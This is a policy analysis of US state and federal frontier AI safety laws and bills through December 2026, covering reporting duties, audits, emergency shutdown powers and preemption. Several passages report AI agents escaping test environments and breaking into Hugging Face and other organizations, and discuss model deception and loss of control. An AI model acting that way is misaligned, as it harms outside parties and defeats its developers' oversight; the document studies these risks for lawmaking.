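Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024. His bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire independent auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill applied only to large, expensive models and could leave out smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

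Newsom then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to implement the report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. According to a California Legislature floor analysis, its official sponsors were three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. SB 53's coverage still depends on size, so its lighter duties probably did more to win his signature than any answer to his stated objection.

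The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about the risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also send the state regular summaries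 of the risks from models they use internally. The power to prohibit in Romney's federal bill did not cover those models.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and precautions rather than setting a safety standard. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow the ones it chose. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly made an existing practice compulsory.

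### How New York and Illinois adapted the text

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original version was closer to SB 1047. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), it would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

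Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats one of California's statements of legislative intent, with "but" changed to "and".

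Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the New York law with California's SB 53 clause by clause. New York adopted California's revenue threshold and reduced its own maximum fines by 90 percent, so a first violation can cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. It kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that SB 53 does not give California's emergency services office.

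The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, after four floor amendments, and the legislature gave it final passage eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The House vote was 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word from California's law. It also requires a yearly independent audit, as did the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as having "no analog in California or New York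 law".

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York; universities exempt | Same thresholds |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
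| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, with help for employees who sue | No rules | Protected, with no new right to sue |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
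| Agency receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The California and Illinois whistleblower rules both protect only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but California gives those employees more help in court. If a California employee proves that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. A court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly posted after Senate passage has the same ban on retaliation but neither of these provisions. It also has a cross-reference error, because it keeps employee reports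 made "under Section 30" out of public records when the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Federal drafters who borrow enacted text would still need a lawyer to check it.

### Who audits the auditors

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. Because each developer writes its own framework, one with weak precautions could pass by following them carefully. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

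But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. Congress responded to that problem in 2002 by creating a board to inspect audit firms, but Illinois has no such board.

California addressed the problem in two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is relevant but does not settle the case. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Senate accepted the weaker final version by 37 votes to 0.

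The other law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell audits of compliance with state law. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the bill's limits on auditors' employment became weaker. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final digest forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit and otherwise relies on a general rule against conflicts of interest. In 2025 the agency reported that an earlier version of the bill would have a "significant fiscal impact" of $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

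Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California will register auditors, though frontier developers won't have to hire them. Congress could combine the two approaches, but neither state has settled what makes a good audit. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on December 1 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers suggested using existing standards bodies. That would leave the hardest part of the work to organizations outside government.

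### Clauses that recur in federal drafts

The compute threshold is the most widely shared clause. It appears in all three state laws, in the Senate bills of Romney and of Hawley and Blumenthal, and in the House's FRONTIER Act of 2026. The states took the number from Biden's 2023 executive order, and later federal drafters could have done the same, so matching text does not prove who copied whom, as in the Affordable Care Act study.

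There is stronger evidence of borrowing in a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic sent to members of Congress in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill uses language from California's laws, including the harm threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The policy framework behind the bill also has a $500 million revenue threshold, but adds an alternative test of more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

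The alternative test would close a gap in the state template. The revenue threshold protects small companies, as intended, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford to build. A start-up with generous investors and few customers could train a frontier model while earning much less than $500 million. In California and Illinois, it would still have to report critical incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers.

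### Utah's HB 286 and the White House letter

The template nearly spread to Republican Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286 in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. Unlike California's frontier law, the bill would also have required companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users to publish a child protection plan if minors were likely to use them.

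A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Utah Senate majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

The White House had no formal power over a state bill, though Trump's Executive Order 14365 had threatened states' broadband money two months earlier. The timing and the committee vote suggest the letter mattered a good deal, although the Senate might have stopped the bill anyway. After opposing the White House, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and won the seat in November.

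Federal pressure seems to have worked in Colorado too. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which was broader than the frontier statutes, with a weaker law based on notices. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. The executive order did not stop New York or Illinois.

The three states that enacted the template all have Democratic governors, so a Utah law would have given Republicans in Congress a version from their own party. The Illinois vote is the best substitute, since every Republican who voted in the state House supported the bill, but it is harder to cite in a Republican caucus than a law signed by a Republican governor.

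### What Congress would still have to write

The states chose an emergency services office, a financial regulator, and an emergency management and homeland security agency to receive reports. Because these choices differ, they don't show which federal agency should run a national law, although using an existing agency was the test most consistently associated with fast passage. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel as Schruers, doubted that existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

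The template also gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. The New York and Illinois laws come closest in form, because from 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it can develop or operate a frontier model in either state. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's safety. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The larger fines are modest too, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

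SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have restricted the release of dangerous models, but the final laws include neither restriction. The surviving text shows what companies and governors would accept in a year without a disaster. After a disaster, members of Congress would probably want the parts that the states removed, which they could not copy from the enacted laws.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In all three states it covers only a "critical safety incident", and the California and Illinois definitions of that term mostly require a death or injury. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into other companies' computers and hurt nobody, its developer might not have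 to report it unless the model also deceived the developer or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

Outsiders also cannot yet judge how well the reporting works. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, and its annual summaries begin in January 2027. New York's begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until then, supporters can point out that companies have operated under SB 53 for eleven months. That is useful evidence that the law's duties are bearable, but little evidence of whether they make anyone safer.

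### Copying state laws or overriding them

The governors who signed these laws wanted Congress to copy them. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states and wrote of the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Pritzker said at his signing ceremony that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Butler made the most specific proposal, which was for Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

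Opponents see the same laws as a reason for Congress to take over. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly treats New York's reporting deadline as another unique standard. Schruers wants one national standard and warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some may leave states where compliance is too difficult.

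His argument is weak for the current frontier laws. The small businesses he worries about do not train models with 10^26 operations, and the conflicts he described came from laws on age verification. A large developer can satisfy all three frontier laws by following the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing the disclosures. His concern is more reasonable for the future, because New York's new office can add requirements and other states may define the same terms differently. Fiefia himself wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of subjects such as children's safety and fraud. Under that division, much of the template would eventually become federal law.

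The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the template's main subjects. A three-year freeze on state AI laws, proposed in another House discussion draft, met wider resistance. Fiefia, who said in December that three years is "a lifetime in AI," was among the 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze in June 2026.

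State laws also mean that companies still face frontier safety rules if a federal bill fails, which was not the case before 2025. This gives companies a stronger reason to want a federal statute and safety advocates less reason to accept a weak one. It could help the two sides agree to national rules in exchange for preemption, or it could let each wait for better terms.

The state texts already allow for such a trade. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state can accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of the state act only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. If Congress chose floor preemption, it would have to specify how to compare state laws with the federal one. A federal law that let a judge halt a dangerous model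 but required no audits would be stronger than the Illinois law on one point and weaker on another. Comparing the two laws clause by clause would preserve the Illinois audit requirement, but comparing them as a whole might not.

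## The federal frontier AI bills written since June 2026 and how ready they are

On June 4, 2026, six days after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft used much of the same template as SB 315. In July they turned its rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is probably the most detailed frontier AI bill introduced in Congress. By December they disagreed about how the bill should affect state laws, and several rival proposals were circulating.

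### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

The June draft covered companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year, the revenue threshold in the state laws. It would have required them to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers.

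The draft put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge. This Commerce Department office already works with several developers on a voluntary basis. According to the legal research group LawAI, the draft gave the center $100 million a year and moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency.

In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The federal audit and transparency duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called the draft one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both frontier safety and preemption. Two technology trade groups supported it, while Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO and other groups criticized the preemption clause. *Unpacking the Great American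 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission as saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had earlier run the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

As a single bill, the draft would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills carrying most of the package in July. The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. Some accounts date the act to June, when only the discussion draft existed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science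 Committee.

One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors could respond within days with a 74-page bill because they had published its basic design seven weeks earlier.

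Unlike the June draft, the July text has no whistleblower section, no expiry date and no new money, apart from a fee that pays for registering developers. It now gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also replaces the three-year freeze on state rules for AI development with a permanent ban on state rules in three areas.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into tiers by size, counting their own and their affiliates' money over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

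| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use every three months; register |
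| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The spending test and the low revenue threshold cover most of the well-funded start-ups that the state laws could miss. But a company has to meet both, so a laboratory that spends billions on training and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier and needs no safety framework.

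The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The under secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Those advances would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

Other drafting errors are simpler. Several provisions cite lettered subsections of section 2, which has only numbered paragraphs. The definition of an affiliate covers companies linked "through an intermediary" but, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, so a developer could argue that its parent's revenue does not count. Legislative counsel could easily correct both errors if Congress gave them the time.

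### Audits and outside assessments

The federal bill's yearly audit of large developers resembles the one in Illinois. But the federal bill gives companies less freedom to write a weak framework, because the under secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.

The very large developers face a harder test. An "independent verification organization", licensed by the under secretary, assesses whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. No state frontier law contains such a standard. It is also hard to apply, because two competent assessors could disagree widely about the benefits of a model that nobody has released. A model expected to bring large medical advances could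 pass with risks that would cause a less useful one to fail.

The organization must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the organization has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The government receives the recommendations and the response. But the section doesn't directly require the developer to follow the recommendations. Its fines of up to $1 million a day apply to failures such as refusing access or not responding. The under secretary's regulations might add that requirement, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

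Licensing would address a weakness in the Illinois law, which has no body to check the auditors. An organization would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose its license if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough of these organizations and whether they are independent.

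The bill also gives the licensed organizations broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to attract firms to a market that barely exists, since liability for one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But with immunity, the main risk for a careless assessor is losing its license.

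Assessments might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law, or later. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first organization gets a license, developers would have up to a year to hire one.

### What developers would have to report

The FRONTIER Act's incident rule is broader than California's and Illinois's because it counts theft of a model or loss of control over it as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It also counts unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Members of the public can also submit reports.

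A developer whose model broke into other companies' computers without hurting anyone would therefore probably have to report the break-in. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that a model that exceeded its instructions during a test was still under control because employees could switch it off. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill defines the term so broadly that it includes ordinary software errors.

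Reports would stay confidential. The under secretary would give Congress anonymized totals once a year, beginning by January 1, 2028.

### The emergency power

Section 8 lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk nearly matches the one in California's SB 53. Both set thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the bill adds help with cyber weapons to the list of causes.

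The secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. If it does, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and the government must show adequate evidence for the order.

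To suspend for longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order expires. If the developer waits until the tenth day to request a hearing and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days of the provisional order remain. A final order lasts 90 days, and every renewal needs new findings.

Courts can block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington can review a final order but can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

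The emergency power would apply from the day the bill became law, as the new-drug rule did in 1938, while most of the bill would apply only after a waiting period. The secretary must consult the under secretary before using the power, but can appoint that official without the Senate's consent.

The power would help most if a developer or assessor noticed a dangerous ability in a model that was still on the company's computers. It would help much less if the model had been stolen or the developer had already published its weights. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, so a thief or someone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model. The power also does not cover dangerous models trained below the compute threshold, or harm that accumulates through many small incidents.

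The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from improvised orders, but if the secretary refuses to act, nobody else in the government can. The consumer bureau's funding rules failed similarly when an acting director declined to ask for the money.

### Section 9 and Trahan's revision

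Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The section bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new" and so fall outside the ban.

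The incident-reporting clause is broader than the rest. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no size threshold, but the federal reporting duty begins at 10^26 operations. A state could lose the power to make the developer of a smaller model report a security breach, even though federal law wouldn't require a report either.

The bill would let states keep their general laws, so injured people could probably still sue developers under them. States could also keep regulating businesses that use AI, protecting minors and setting rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for up to $1 million a day. That penalty is stronger than those in the states' own frontier AI laws, which the bill would override.

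On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that changed section 9 to floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act does would survive. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revision would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

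Her change moves the bill closer to the safety groups' position. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations asked the Senate to let states go beyond federal rules. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which wants a single national rule, has less reason to support the new version. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and is weak evidence about frontier laws, because those laws affect only a few companies.

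### Other proposals for disclosure and testing

Anthropic's private draft resembles the FRONTIER Act but would make it much harder for the government to block a model. According to Baker Botts, covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only over a near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the risk would have to meet the FRONTIER Act's casualty or damage threshold.

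Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue the order first and defend it later. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reaction from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the department would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thought this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, partly because the draft also limits what state courts can order.

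Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, was less hostile, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on regulations and emergency shutdowns. He also gave the best argument for those weaknesses, that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse these powers. He preferred Anthropic's rules on auditors' access to information, but objected that the government would not license the auditors, so developers could choose whichever one was cheapest and least troublesome.

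Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. In June, the company's policy framework had said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed federal rules at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, considered the draft weaker than the framework and replied that Anthropic was not meeting its own condition.

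The court procedure is a reasonable safeguard when evaluators find a danger weeks before release, because the department has time to assemble its case, but it is poorly suited to a fast-moving emergency. The draft's halting power also would not apply to a model that helped someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon, a case the FRONTIER Act covers.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on October 7. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan in which NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. The risks Cantwell lists include AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping from secure test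 environments. The plan would address dangers that testers can find beforehand, but the outline does not explain what the government could do about a model that turned out to be dangerous once in use.

Democratic Senators Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the election, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of another bill. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their bill. Senate negotiators were working on an unpublished draft that would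 let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Kill switches, liability and a ban

An order to stop a model works only if the developer can quickly carry it out. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a kill-switch bill in the Senate.

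A kill switch would help if a company's own agents began attacking other computers and somebody noticed in time. It could not recall a stolen or published model, or information that a model had already given to someone building a weapon. The kill-switch requirement would work well with the FRONTIER Act, which would give an official the power to order the shutdown that the switch makes technically possible.

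Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, took a narrower approach to agents. They announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, citing an attack in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. WLRN reports that the bill would have NIST develop ways to discover and control agents. Its guidelines would cover how organizations can track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The bill might help a company notice an intruder sooner, but it would do little about a model that gave a person dangerous advice, and guidelines would not stop a developer from taking the risk.

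Liability bills, including proposals by Trahan and by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, rely on courts to make developers careful. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also asked the new Congress for AI liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues. Liability works best when a particular person or company has suffered a loss and can show which model caused it. A hacked company could be in that position, but after a near miss nobody would have damages to claim. The largest disasters could cost more than any developer could pay.

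The most restrictive proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. On September 3 they announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence AI". According to the summary WLRN quotes, the ban would cover systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as any system able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government.

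The ban is meant for the disaster that the other bills handle worst, a model so capable that nobody could switch it off, but it would be difficult to apply. Under the compute threshold, which has its own faults, developers can know before training starts whether the law will apply. Under the ban, they may learn that a model matches human abilities only after building it. "Match" could also mean equaling an average person at most tasks or the best specialists at all of them, and the choice would decide whether the ban covered models already on sale. If the term were read narrowly, the ban would not cover incidents caused by less capable systems, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Somebody would have to settle the definition before the idea could become a workable bill.

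### How the proposals score in early December 2026

The table applies the seven readiness tests to the main proposals. "Unclear" means WLRN's description does not identify an agency to run the law.

| Proposal | Text | Committee record | Sponsors | Agency | Disputes | Harm | Route | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met | Three sponsors from each party, all in the House; new office inside Commerce |
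| Trahan's revision, November | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met | Published only as a summary; Obernolte has not agreed |
| Anthropic's draft | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | No announced sponsor; slow procedure for halting a model |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | Met | Not met | Partly met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Requires tests but lets any tested model go on sale |
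| Cantwell's framework | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Principles only, but from a likely committee chair |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Met | Not met | Partly met | Unclear | Not met | Partly met | Not met | One sponsor from each party; little use after a theft |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Guidelines from NIST; covers agents only |
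| Sanders-Casar ban | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Unclear | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Sponsors in both chambers but no Republican; definition unsettled |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act meets the text test because, despite its faulty cross-references, it is a complete bill in legislative form. It meets the harm test because it covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, requires reports before anyone is hurt, and lets an official stop a model. The only earlier proposal to meet the harm test, the Center for AI Policy's model bill, had no sponsor in Congress. The FRONTIER Act gets partial credit on the agency test. Commerce already exists, but the under secretary would need a new staff and the bill provides almost no money.

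The scores for sponsors are the most likely to change. Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025 and could chair it again in January, which would give her more control over the schedule than any sponsor of the FRONTIER Act has. Moran is one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act gets partial credit on disputes because guidelines give opponents less to fight about than licenses or bans. This is a guess, since Congress has not debated the bill.

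None of the eight bills has had a committee vote, and none has a dependable route to the floor. In September, Obernolte hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote in December on a bill combining it with the rest of the package. His dispute with Trahan makes that timetable harder to keep, because the combined bill was supposed to have bipartisan support.

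Bills still pending in this Congress expire on January 3, 2027. That would set the FRONTIER Act back little, since no committee has approved it and Trahan is rewriting it anyway. The eleven companion bills would lose the Science Committee's July votes and have to start again in a new Congress with a Democratic majority.

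## Why the AI incidents of 2026 have not yet produced a federal law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organizations during security tests, according to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). In September some executives at both companies asked the government to limit the speed of AI development, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. By December 1 neither chamber of Congress had voted on a frontier AI bill.

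In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a newly prominent problem and several draft bills. Events from July to December offer some evidence of what else it needed to pass a law.

### The Senate leadership draft

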